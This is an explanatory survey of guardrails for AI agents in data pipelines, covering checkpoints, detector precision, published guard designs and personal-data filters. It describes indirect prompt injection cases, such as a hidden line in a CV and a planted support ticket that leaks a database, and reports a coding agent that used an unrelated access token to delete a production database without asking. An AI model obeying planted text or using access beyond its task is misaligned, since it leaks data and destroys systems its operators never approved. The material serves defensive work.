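# Guardrail agents and policy enforcement in data-processing pipelines: what they catch, what they miss and how they are tested

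## What a guardrail does in a data pipeline

A guardrail is a software component that checks data, or another program's proposed action, against a policy. It is separate from the programs that process the data, and it can pass, change, hold or block what it checks. A data pipeline is a series of processing steps that carries data from where it arrives to where someone uses it. Companies now give some of those steps to AI agents, which choose their own sequence of actions, and a guardrail limits the damage when an agent chooses badly.

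An AI agent combines a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text, with ordinary software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts as a model that plans and picks actions, a memory, and tools, which are functions that read from the outside world or change it. A tool call is the agent's request to a tool, for example to fetch one customer's record, and the tool output is what the tool returns. The model reads the output, picks the next action, and continues until the task is finished.

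### A pipeline of four agents

Suppose a company processes customer complaints with four agents. An intake agent collects support tickets from a mailbox and a web form. A cleaning agent removes duplicates, corrects dates and looks up the sender in the customer database. A summary agent reduces each ticket to a few lines, and a database agent writes those lines into the customer's record. At the end of the day, the pipeline sends a digest to the support managers. A downstream agent is one that acts on data after a guardrail has handled it.

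The company also has a policy, a set of written or coded rules about who or what may read, change, combine or send which data. The database agent may update only the record of the customer who filed the ticket. No agent may send customer data outside the company. The summary agent may see personal data only if the summary needs it. Personal data, often called PII (personally identifiable information), is information that identifies a person, such as a name, address or social security number.

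A filter on the digest could not enforce all of this. When LLMs only answered questions, a company could protect privacy at a single point, the answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue in *Agents That Know Too Much* that agents working with data have removed that single point. Sensitive information also passes through the queries an agent writes, the rows it retrieves, the arguments it gives to tools, its stored memory and its messages to other agents. For example, if the cleaning agent fetches a customer's whole record to check one date, the model also reads the payment history in that record and may copy it into memory. A check on the digest would not detect this, because the payment history never appears there.

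### Overreach and planted text

Agents can break a policy without an attacker. A database agent needs to write to only one record at a time, but its credential may give it access to the whole database. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. If the agent confuses two customers with the same name, it overwrites the wrong record, and the database accepts the change because the credential is valid.

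The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent running on the model Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the company's production database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent had run into a credential mismatch in the staging environment, where developers try out changes. Without stopping to ask, it searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume.

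The other source of violations is text planted by outsiders. Anyone can file a support ticket, for example, and the agents that process tickets will read it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data that an agent will read, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies. In direct prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker is the user who types the prompt (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, *Agentic AI Security*, 2025). NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term agent hijacking when planted instructions lead an agent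 to take unintended, harmful actions.

Prompt injection works because an LLM receives instructions and data as one stream of text and uses all of it to predict what comes next. In a parameterised database query, by contrast, the programmer fixes the command and passes the user's text separately as a value, so the database never executes that text. David C finds no equivalent inside an LLM and concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, only reduce its likelihood and impact. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise treats it as a problem with no permanent fix.

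A 2025 demonstration by the security firm General Analysis closely resembles the ticket pipeline. It used an assistant connected to a database hosted by Supabase. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* describes a developer asking the assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions. The assistant has enough access to carry them out on tables that the ticket's author could never open. It then writes the private data into a text field that the attacker can read, according to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). Supabase knew of no customer who had suffered such a leak. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and had experimented with LLM classifiers, but found that these measures only reduced the risk.

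A guardrail that looks for planted instructions does not catch overreach, as in the PocketOS case, where there was no outsider's text to find. A guardrail that checks the proposed action can catch both planted instructions and overreach, since deleting a production database violates the policy whatever led the agent to try it. Some attacks also contain no instructions. Kim and colleagues list malicious data injection separately, and one of their examples is a false value in a sensitive financial field. In the ticket pipeline, that might be a refund request with somebody else's bank account number, which a detector of planted instructions would treat as an ordinary ticket.

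Access rights alone cannot determine whether an agent's action is safe, because the same credential may be safe at one moment and risky the next. Microsoft gives the example of an access token for the chat service Slack in its introduction to the Agent Control Specification, a format for writing agent policies. The token is harmless while the agent posts a meeting summary, but once the agent has read a confidential document, using the same token could leak that document.

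### Four places to check

According to Microsoft's documentation, a guardrail in Foundry, its platform for building agents, can scan at four points: the user's input, a tool call, a tool's response and the final output. The Agent Control Specification has eight points, including the agent's start-up and shutdown, and *MAS-Guard* (2026) adds a check when a tool is first registered. The ticket pipeline needs only the four basic points, with an arriving ticket in place of the user's input.

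| Position | In the ticket pipeline | Can still prevent | Too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entering the pipeline | A new ticket, before the intake agent reads it | Personal data or planted text in the ticket reaching any agent | The ticket's arrival in the company's mailbox |
| Tool output, before an agent reads it | A customer record on its way to the cleaning agent | Surplus data or planted text reaching that agent | The call itself, with anything it changed or disclosed |
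| Proposed action, before it runs | An update to a customer's record | The write, deletion or message | The agent's reading of the data, and the effect of planted text on its plan |
| Final output | The digest, before the managers receive it | Disclosure to the managers | Every earlier write, message and disclosure |

The entry check protects the most agents at once, but it misses anything the agents fetch later. For example, checking today's ticket won't reveal a note that someone planted in the customer database last year. The note reaches the cleaning agent as tool output, so only a check on that output can catch it in time.

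A guardrail that checks a tool's output can't undo what the tool has already done. According to Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, a guardrail can deny a tool call before it runs. After the call, it can let the output through or change it, but a denial only produces a warning. This hardly matters for a lookup, because the guardrail can still strip the output before the model sees it, but it can't recall an email the tool has sent.

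The check on a proposed action is the last one that can stop a change to the outside world, and it can draw on the most evidence. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which the guardrail receives the agent's current plan, the tool it is about to call and the exact arguments, so it could compare the customer number in a database update with the one on the ticket. The check comes too late to keep data from the agent making the call, such as a payment history that the cleaning agent has already read but did not need.

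*Persona Guardrail* (2026) places a check at the end of the pipeline that can block a response even after an attack has influenced the agent. This is useful when the response itself would cause harm, such as a digest that lists customers' addresses. It does not prevent or reverse an update that the database agent has already made, because it checks only the final output.

Turning on a guardrail does not necessarily enable all four checks. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail covers a risk only at user input and final output, nothing scans tool calls or tool responses for that risk, however strict the model's settings are.

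### What a guardrail can do with a violation

A guardrail's simplest responses are to pass an item unchanged or block it. Other responses let the work continue, such as masking part of the data. For example, Strands Agents' documentation includes an example that finds social security numbers in an outgoing email by their digit pattern and replaces them with a marker. The rest of the message goes out as written.

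A guardrail can also rewrite a ticket by removing a suspicious passage and keeping the complaint, or return a proposed action to the agent with an explanation and let the agent try again. *GuardianAgentBench* uses the second method for tool calls. If a call lacks a customer number, the guardrail returns it with a message identifying the missing field, and the agent revises its plan. After a set number of failed attempts, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

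A guardrail can also hold an action until a person approves it. OpenAI's developer guide suggests this for actions with side effects, such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. This check depends on the person's attention, and Supabase, which recommends keeping manual approval switched on, warns that users will tire of it.

Guardrails that check the same call may return different decisions. Strands Agents resolves this with a fixed order of priority: denial, a request for approval, feedback to the agent, and then a change to the content. Not every product offers all these responses. For agents, Foundry's general documentation lists only one action when a risk is detected, which is to annotate and block the item.

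### Misses, false alarms and rare attacks

A guardrail can miss a violation (a false negative) or raise a false alarm (a false positive) by flagging permitted data or a permitted action. After a miss, a downstream agent may act on planted text, while a false alarm may cause the pipeline to drop a real complaint. Shire and Kim (2026) observe in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector's block is final because the input never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes rephrase a request that a model has refused.

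Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real violations that the guardrail catches. A guardrail that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items that the guardrail flags.

Many detectors give each item a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. To compare detectors fairly, a tester can set each one's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless items, then measure the share of violations it still catches, which is its recall at 1% false alarms. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, argues for this kind of measure because a guardrail that screens every tool output processes far more harmless outputs than planted ones. Detectors differ widely in recall, and the best one in one of Liu's tests, on simulated office,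 banking and travel tasks, reached 82%.

Those figures look good until attacks are rare. Suppose the ticket pipeline produces 100,000 tool outputs, and 100 of them carry planted instructions. A detector with 82% recall and 1% false alarms sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,081 | 98,919 | 100,000 |

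Of the 1,081 alarms, 82 are real. That is about 8%, or one alarm in thirteen. The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision, and Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it as a formula. With p for the share of items that carry an attack:

precision = (p × recall) ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

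In the example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to about 45%. Perfect recall would raise it only to about 9%, although it would also eliminate the 18 misses. Precision depends just as much on the share of attacks. If half the items in a test set were attacks, 99% of the original detector's alarms would be real. Many published test sets are closer to that share than to the pipeline's. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that examine records of agents' behaviour. In the test sets that mixed normal samples with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples.

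In one study, a detector ranked an attacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but when attacked sessions made up 2% of the total, it raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the detector's precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, between 4% and 12%. Google's security researchers had the same problem when they scanned a large public archive of web pages for planted instructions. False positives overwhelmed the early results, and many came from research papers and security articles that quoted such instructions to explain them. A support desk for a security product would receive tickets quoting such instructions every day.

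Precision also affects which response to an alarm is practical for a company. If a person reviews every flagged output at two minutes each, the 1,081 alarms take 36 hours and turn up 82 attacks. Automatic blocking avoids that work but discards 999 harmless outputs, and some of the tickets they belong to will stall. In either case, 18 planted instructions have already reached the agents.

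## Published designs that put a guard before the working agents

Researchers and companies have published several designs in which a guardrail checks data or proposed actions before other agents or systems use them. Six from between December 2025 and October 2026 give enough detail to follow step by step, but the evidence for them varies greatly. *Persona Guardrail* reports how many violations its guard misses. *MAS-Guard* reports how many attacks succeed, a related but different measure. Of the other four, two measure how well pipelines run, one measures how much the guard alters the data, and one describes an architecture without testing it.

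### Guards in data engineering

Data pipelines break when a supplier renames a column, a delivery arrives late or a server runs short of memory. *Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI* (Kirubakaran, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which four agents handle such problems. One watches for anomalies, one adjusts computing resources, one responds to changes in the data's structure, and one chooses how to recover from a failure. The agents can only propose actions, such as replaying yesterday's data. A policy engine checks each proposal against written rules on cost, access, compliance and recovery. Proposals that pass go to the orchestrator, the software that schedules the pipeline's jobs. The agents may not write executable code, and they can reach the orchestrator only through approved interfaces.

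The researchers ran this system on public data, including New York taxi trips, and introduced changed columns, late data and competition for computing power. They compared it with a pipeline that used fixed resources, preset retries and human repairs. The agents cut average recovery time by about 45%, cost by about 25% and manual interventions by more than 70%. This is evidence that agents can repair pipelines under a policy, but it shows little about the guard. The results do not include how many forbidden actions the agents proposed or how many the policy engine stopped, and if the agents proposed none, the results would have been the same without the guard.

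An agent that writes code needs a different check. Cisco's kRAIG turns a plain-language request into a data pipeline and writes a new tool when no existing one fits. Siva, Cheung and colleagues (2026) warn in *kRAIG* that such a tool could accidentally delete or truncate data. Before the pipeline runs, a language model therefore inspects it for destructive operations, such as dropping a database table. The system rejects an unsafe pipeline or sanitises it automatically. For high-risk operations, the agent must also use a fixed set of tools with read-only access or narrowly limited write access.

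The restricted tools matter because the inspecting model might miss a harmful step. A read-only tool cannot delete a table even if the model misses the command. The inspection could also raise false alarms. In the ticket pipeline, a check for bulk deletions might stop the cleaning agent from removing duplicate tickets, which is its job.

Siva and colleagues tested kRAIG on eight tasks from ELT-Bench, a benchmark for agents that extract, load and transform data. It succeeded at extraction and loading 75% of the time and at transformation 25% of the time. Those scores measure whether kRAIG builds working pipelines. The researchers did not measure either kind of error in the inspection, so the results don't show how many destructive pipelines it let through.

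Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, propose checks on both what the agents read and what they do. A failed job's logs may contain passwords or customer records, so a gateway removes secrets, personal data and unnecessary entries before the logs reach any model. Fixed rules handle familiar failures without a model. For unfamiliar ones, a triage agent groups related alerts, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, and a planning agent picks a repair from an approved list. If nothing on the list fits, the planning agent can only pass the case to an engineer.

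Each repair has a risk tier that determines who must approve it. In the example policy, the system can rerun a failed task automatically up to five times a day per pipeline. Reloading a block of data requires one person's approval and a diagnosis confidence of at least 0.8. The system can recommend changing a table's structure, but a person has to make the change.

The confidence threshold helps only if the stated confidence matches how often the diagnosis is right. Eshun and colleagues warn that a language model will produce a fluent explanation whether or not the evidence supports it. They also expect people to approve repairs too readily once the agent is usually right, and suggest auditing samples of its diagnoses. They call their paper prescriptive rather than empirical. It includes a small working demonstration, but no measurements of what the gateway fails to remove or how often the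 tiers let a harmful repair through.

*An Agentic Software Framework for Data Governance under DPDP* (Kulkarni and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a guard for requests to read personal data, based on India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act. A request contains an email address, a purpose and the columns the requester wants. One agent rates the requester's trustworthiness, and another rates the data's sensitivity using 20 rules derived from the Act. A fixed mapping from the two ratings determines how the data is released. For example, a highly trusted requester may receive low-sensitivity data unchanged, while a requester with low trust receives highly sensitive data only after it is masked or encrypted.

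In one example, a requester with a Gmail address cited organisational use and asked for people's incomes, loan status and monthly spending. The system rated the requester as moderately trustworthy and the data as highly sensitive, so it masked the data partially. In the published output, it kept the last two digits before the decimal point of each income and replaced each earlier digit with an asterisk. Anyone who counts the asterisks can still tell an income above one million from a lower one.

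The trust model reached 98% accuracy on synthetic data, but the test was easy. The model distinguishes two kinds of email address and three kinds of purpose, so a table of the six combinations could do the same job. The rating also depends on the requester stating the purpose honestly.

A more serious weakness is that the system rates data as low sensitivity by default if no rule matches the combination of columns, sector and data owner. Kulkarni and Ramanathan reason that the Act does not explicitly protect combinations it does not list. But the repository has only 20 rules for ten sectors, so a gap in the rules could lead the system to release sensitive data unmasked.

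Kulkarni and Ramanathan's main measure, the anonymisation score, would not reveal such a miss. It averages how much the guard changed each value, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete anonymisation. A guard that masked a harmless column and released a medical diagnosis could therefore get the same score as one that did the reverse. The average scores ranged from 0.35 for government data to 0.63 for e-commerce, social media and telecoms.

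Masking the answer to one request also does not control what an agent does with several answers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly objects that filters that inspect data in transit cannot evaluate the agent's plan. It proposes limiting which data the agent may retrieve before it retrieves any.

### Guards for teams of agents

In a team of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a guard has to check messages as well as tool calls. *MAS-Guard*, from Oracle, gives each agent a charter that describes its role and lists the message formats it may handle, the topics and data types it must avoid, and the capabilities it may use. In the ticket pipeline, for example, the summary agent's charter might prohibit bank details. A control plane connects the charters to the running agents and defines which agents may message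 each other.

When an agent sends a message, code checks the route and the format, and a language model checks the content against the sender's and receiver's charters. If the message passes, it goes to the next agent. Separate local checks on each agent look for malicious instructions in user input and tool outputs, and for tool calls that don't match what the user asked for. These checks require access to the agent's internal operation. If an outside company runs the agent, the guard may be able to check only the messages going in and out.

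The researchers tested the system on six benchmarks with 6,615 attack cases and 1,850 harmless ones. Attack success fell from 27.1% to 4.8% with agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. The agents succeeded on only 50% to 59% of harmless tasks without the guard, and the guard lowered that rate by just 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

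The attack success rate of 4.8% counts only attacks that passed the guard and then succeeded against the agent. The guard may have missed more, because the agent can ignore an attack that reaches it. About 73% of attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra failed even without a guard. An agent may also finish a harmless task despite a false alarm, so the success rate on harmless tasks does not show how often the guard raised one. The researchers tuned the local checks on separate data with a limit of 1% false positives, but they report no false-alarm rate for the final tests.

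The policies in some of these tests were also unusually complete. For AgentLeak, which tests whether agents leak private data, a program filled in the charters with the fields that each case allowed and prohibited. A company would have to supply such lists for its own tasks. Even with these lists, the language model sometimes made mistakes, and in one harmless case it blocked a document request that contained only authorised fields.

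*Persona Guardrail*, from Uber, protects assistants that deal with customers. It checks the user's message before the assistant reads it and the assistant's response before the user receives it. It either passes each one unchanged or blocks it. A central registry stores a separate list of permitted requests and responses for each assistant, and a single language model applies the right list. All the assistants also share a blocklist of known attacks.

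Uber built a test set called PAGE, with 2,180 labelled messages for assistants that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. The main results cover 2,000 of these messages, and the guard should block 996 of them. Those 996 include attacks as well as harmless requests that belong to a different assistant, such as asking a banking assistant to book a flight.

| Policy given to the guard | Recall | False alarms |
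|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted requests and responses | 90.1% | 3.7% |
| Permitted list, revised after a review of errors | 95.3% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 51.0% | 8.7% |
| Permitted list and blocklist | 98.0% | 8.2% |

The blocklist alone caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of the requests outside the assistant's job. Adding the permitted list reduced misses from 47 to 20 but raised false alarms from 36 to 82. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A bank might accept the extra false alarms for transfers but not for questions about opening hours.

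Uber revised the list after studying errors in the test set, which could have inflated the result. It therefore repeated the process, using half the data for the revision and the other half for testing. The guard missed 4.8% of violations and flagged 3.2% of permitted messages, so the improvement held for messages from the same test set that had not been used for the revision.

However, violations made up half of Uber's main test. If they made up one message in 1,000, as in the earlier ticket pipeline example, only one in 39 of this guard's alarms would be real.

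Uber also had other AI models try repeatedly to get past the guard. Even when these models had the exact list of permitted requests, the guard blocked more than 85% of the strongest model's attacks. But the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so an attacker that refuses less often might do better. None of these tests covered instructions planted in tool outputs or unauthorised tool calls, so the 95.3% recall is not evidence that the guard would catch a note hidden in the ticket pipeline's customer database.

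Uber reports that the guard's wrongful-block rate in production is below 1% and its wrongful-allow rate is below 2%, but doesn't give the sample sizes. The system also rejects, without classifying them, the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit. It is unclear whether the production figures include those rejections.

### One shared guard or one for each agent

A company can share a guard's policy, the software that applies it, or both across its assistants. Uber shares the model and the blocklist but keeps a separate permitted list for each assistant. It can therefore protect every assistant from an attack by adding it to the blocklist once, and can change one assistant's permitted list without changing the others. The same model can still perform unevenly across subjects. On PAGE, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of permitted travel messages and 6.4% of permitted banking messages.

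A shared guard can also detect violations that a guard on any single agent would miss. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts it in a budget report, and a sales agent that emails the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, but together they leak the payroll data. The system's guard records sensitive values when an agent first retrieves them and can recognise them when another agent later tries to send them. On 1,220 test cases, the system caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 2.0% of safe ones. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the shared record contributed.

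*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) also argues for central control, but notes that it works only if all traffic passes through the guard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a central gateway as simpler to run and audit, but also as a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck. If the gateway stops working, it either makes every agent wait (failing closed) or lets them all continue without its protection (failing open). The control plane in *MAS-Guard* fails open when its checks exceed a time limit, which was 45 seconds in the tests.

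Tampering is another risk. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker who changes a shared guardrail's configuration could weaken every agent at once. The change might look like a legitimate update to monitoring systems, because all the agents would behave the same way. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure how often it does. Giving each agent its own configuration would limit the damage but leave the company with more configurations to maintain and protect.

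Separate guards may make the same mistakes if they use the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-part classification system, tested on network intrusions and hospital readmissions. The system's joint error rate was 3.5 times what independent errors would produce. Two guards that each miss 5% of violations would both miss 0.25% of them if their errors were independent, but about 0.9% with the same multiplier. The study did not use language models, so the multiplier for guards that do could be quite different.

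The most direct evidence on combining local and team-wide checks comes from *MAS-Guard*. The researchers switched parts of the system off and measured attack success again, using agents that ran on GPT-5.6-Terra:

| Benchmark | No guard | Local checks only | Team-wide checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena: attacks that spread between agents | 24.0% | 23.8% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak: leaks of private data | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
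| TAMAS: attacks on teams, including colluding agents | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| OmniLeak: leaks through a database agent | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ASB: malicious tool use by one agent | 44.6% | 15.0% | 38.9% | 13.2% |
| OverThink: planted text that wastes one agent's computation | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| All cases | 27.1% | 7.8% | 22.0% | 4.8% |

Local checks have better overall figures, but these depend heavily on the mix of tests. OverThink supplies 35% of the attacks, and the researchers installed no team-wide content checks for it. On ACIArena, AgentLeak and TAMAS, team-wide checks stopped more attacks than local ones. In one TAMAS case, an attacker posing as a director turned a request about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The local checks allowed it, but the charter check detected that it exceeded the agent's authority.

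Another experiment suggests that a team-wide check works better than making every agent responsible for safety. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), teams of one manager agent and eight coding agents built software to detect sepsis. With the model Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. Telling every coding agent that it was responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with one agent that had the authority to fix problems anywhere in the system. That agent was part of the working team, so the result applies only indirectly to separate guardrails.

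*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a design that combines both approaches. A small guard beside each agent applies local rules, such as removing personal data, and forwards calls to a central gateway, which applies rules that involve several agents. In the ticket pipeline, the guard beside the cleaning agent could remove payment history from a customer's record before the agent reads it. The gateway could enforce the ban on sending customer data outside the company, using a record of what all four agents had retrieved.

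## Finding and masking personal data

A personal-data filter finds the personal data in a text, then replaces it before passing the text on. It can't replace what it hasn't found, so most published tests measure the first step. Filters are for free text, such as the body of a support ticket, where a customer may mention a phone number, a diagnosis or a neighbour's name anywhere. When data comes in labelled database columns, a fixed rule can mask a whole column without searching.

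The best place for the filter is before the text reaches a language model. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Redacting Personal Data* that companies also copy prompts into application logs and debugging records. If the filter cleans only the logs, the model provider still receives the unfiltered text.

### How a filter finds personal data

The simplest detectors use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the layout of text. The pattern for a US social security number is three digits, two digits and four digits, separated by hyphens. Regular expressions work well for identifiers with a rigid format and take almost no computing time.

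Some identifiers also contain a check digit, which lets the filter reject numbers that have the right format but are invalid. For a US bank routing number, the filter multiplies the nine digits by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3, 7 and 1, and the results must add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 123456780 gives 150 and passes, while 123456789 gives 159 and fails. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026), which describes a filter for chatbot queries, notes that this check removes roughly 90% of the false alarms caused by random nine-digit numbers.

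Social security numbers have no check digit, and Microsoft warns that a driver's licence number could be any nine-digit number. Filters therefore also check the words around these numbers. Jathanna's filter flags a licence number only if a phrase such as "license number" appears within 60 characters. This avoids false alarms on order numbers but misses any licence number a customer types without a label.

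Names have no fixed format, so filters find them with named-entity recognition. A model trained on labelled text uses each word and its neighbours to predict whether the word is part of the name of a person, place or organisation. It can recognise names that are on no list, but small changes in the text can cause errors. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter that found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

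A large language model can use more of the context than the other methods can. It receives the text and a list of the types of personal data to look for, and returns the matching words with their types. It can tell a student called Alex from a character called Alex in a maths problem. But it is much slower, and its answer may be unusable if it doesn't follow the requested format.

Many filters combine these methods. Microsoft's *Presidio*, a well-known open-source toolkit, uses regular expressions, checksums, fixed rules and named-entity recognition, and can also connect to outside models. Its detectors, called recognizers, give each match a confidence score, which nearby context words can raise. A company can add its own recognizers and set a minimum score for reporting a match. A separate module then replaces the matches. Microsoft warns that Presidio may not find all sensitive information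 and advises companies to use other protections as well.

Jathanna tested a filter that runs regular expressions, then a named-entity model from the spaCy software library, and then a second, small language model that checks uncertain matches and looks for items the others missed. On 1,060 synthetic queries, regular expressions alone found 49% of the personal data. Adding spaCy raised this to 95%, and adding the small language model raised it to 97%.

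### Merging matches and replacing them

Several detectors may flag the same text. In an email address, for example, a name detector might flag the part before the @ sign, while a pattern matches the whole address. Replacing only the name would leave the rest of the address visible. Yashwant and colleagues therefore sort the matches by starting position, put longer matches first, and skip any match that overlaps one already chosen. Jathanna's filter avoids most overlaps by hiding each match from later detectors.

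The filter then replaces each match with a placeholder or a surrogate. A placeholder shows what kind of data was there, such as "PERSON_1" or "PHONE_NUMBER_2". The numbers let a downstream agent tell a customer from a neighbour, which it couldn't do if both became "REDACTED". However, the numbering is wrong when the filter fails to link two mentions of the same person. The design by Yashwant and colleagues numbers "Andre Kowalczyk" and a later "Andre" as different people, so a summary agent could conclude that the ticket involves two people.

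A surrogate is an invented value of the same type as the original, such as a different name or a social security number in a valid format, and it keeps the text natural. Jathanna compared original queries with their filtered versions using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Queries with surrogates scored 95%, against 82% for queries with Presidio's placeholders. These scores apply only to the queries, and a model's answers to them may differ by more or less.

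Surrogates also give an attacker fewer clues. Jathanna asked a language model, Claude Haiku, to recover 196 hidden values from 100 filtered queries. It recovered three from the queries with placeholders and none from those with surrogates. But surrogates can also hide the filter's mistakes. Larson and Leach (2026) observe in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that readers can no longer assume a plausible social security number is real, so any number the filter missed is harder to pick out.

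Some agents need the real value. The database agent in the ticket pipeline can't look up a customer called "PERSON_1", and it might find the wrong customer if it searches for a surrogate. The filter can store a table of originals and replacements and restore the originals before the lookup. That table is itself personal data, so Jathanna's filter encrypts it and keeps it on the user's device. Restoration can fail if a model rewords a surrogate, for example by shortening a full name. Jathanna found no such failures in tests, but a failure in the ticket pipeline would put an invented name in a real customer's record.

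### Sensitive details and disguised names

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters find the kinds of data that could do the most harm. They generated 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages, covering 51 types of personal data, and ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records. The types they class as highly sensitive include health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, criminal offences and dates of birth.

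The table below gives each detector's recall on that group and its F1 score over all types of data. F1 combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1. The overlap score accepts a match that covers any part of the item, while the exact score requires the same start and end.

| Detector | Recall, high-sensitivity items | F1, any overlap | F1, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% | 0.195 | 0.145 |
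| GLiNER, a multilingual entity model | 42% | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% | 0.512 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 0.597 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 0.636 | 0.602 |

Presidio missed 93% of the high-sensitivity items and 77% of the low-sensitivity ones, such as cities and job titles. The large language models did much better but still missed about a quarter of the high-sensitivity items. The Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2026, has only eight broad categories. Much of its recall on high-sensitivity items came from its labels for IDs and accounts, and it did poorly on religion.

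The language models' lead may be smaller on real data. Vats and colleagues note that generated text often states a religion or illness in distinctive words, which are easier to recognise than a passing hint. The sensitivity labels are also uncertain. People who checked a sample agreed well on the type of data and where it was, but their agreement on sensitivity was low after correcting for chance.

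Presidio found 23% of items written in full, but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, and 7% of obfuscated ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%, but both did worse on obfuscated items. Some of those misses are harmless, because the obfuscated group includes text that someone has already masked, such as "[NAME]". But it also includes text with scanning errors, such as a zero in place of the letter O, which a person could still read.

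### Messy text

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared tidy English text with the kind people type in a hurry. They filled templates with invented personal data to make 100 clean examples and 560 messy ones, which included typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation and a mix of English and Spanish. They tested spaCy alone, Presidio, and Qwen2.5-3B, a language model small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

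| Type of data | Presidio, clean | Presidio, messy | Qwen, clean | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Locations | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone numbers | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Social security numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Credit card numbers | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |

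Presidio found every social security number in both the clean and messy sets. Qwen missed 22.3% of the names in the messy set and even more in the clean set, so messiness doesn't explain why it missed them. Presidio uses spaCy to find names, so the two have the same results for names.

Some of Qwen's misses matter less for masking than they appear to, because Zafar and Nowaczyk counted an item as found only if the detector also gave it the right type. Qwen often labelled a credit card number as a social security number or treated a city as part of a street address. A filter that masks every type would have removed the data in both cases. Presidio more often missed a card number because unusual spacing broke the pattern.

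The low recall for locations may also reflect the test data. The software that filled in the templates invents city names such as "Salaston" and "Kellieborough", which the detectors almost never recognised. The detectors might do better on tickets that mention real cities, such as Chicago.

Other failures would expose personal data regardless of how the results were scored. Presidio's email pattern could not match an address written as "john at gmail dot com". Qwen returned output that the software couldn't read for 14 of the 560 messy examples (2.5%). For some casual messages, it returned an empty list. A pipeline can detect unreadable output and hold the ticket, but an empty list looks the same as a correct answer for a ticket without personal data.

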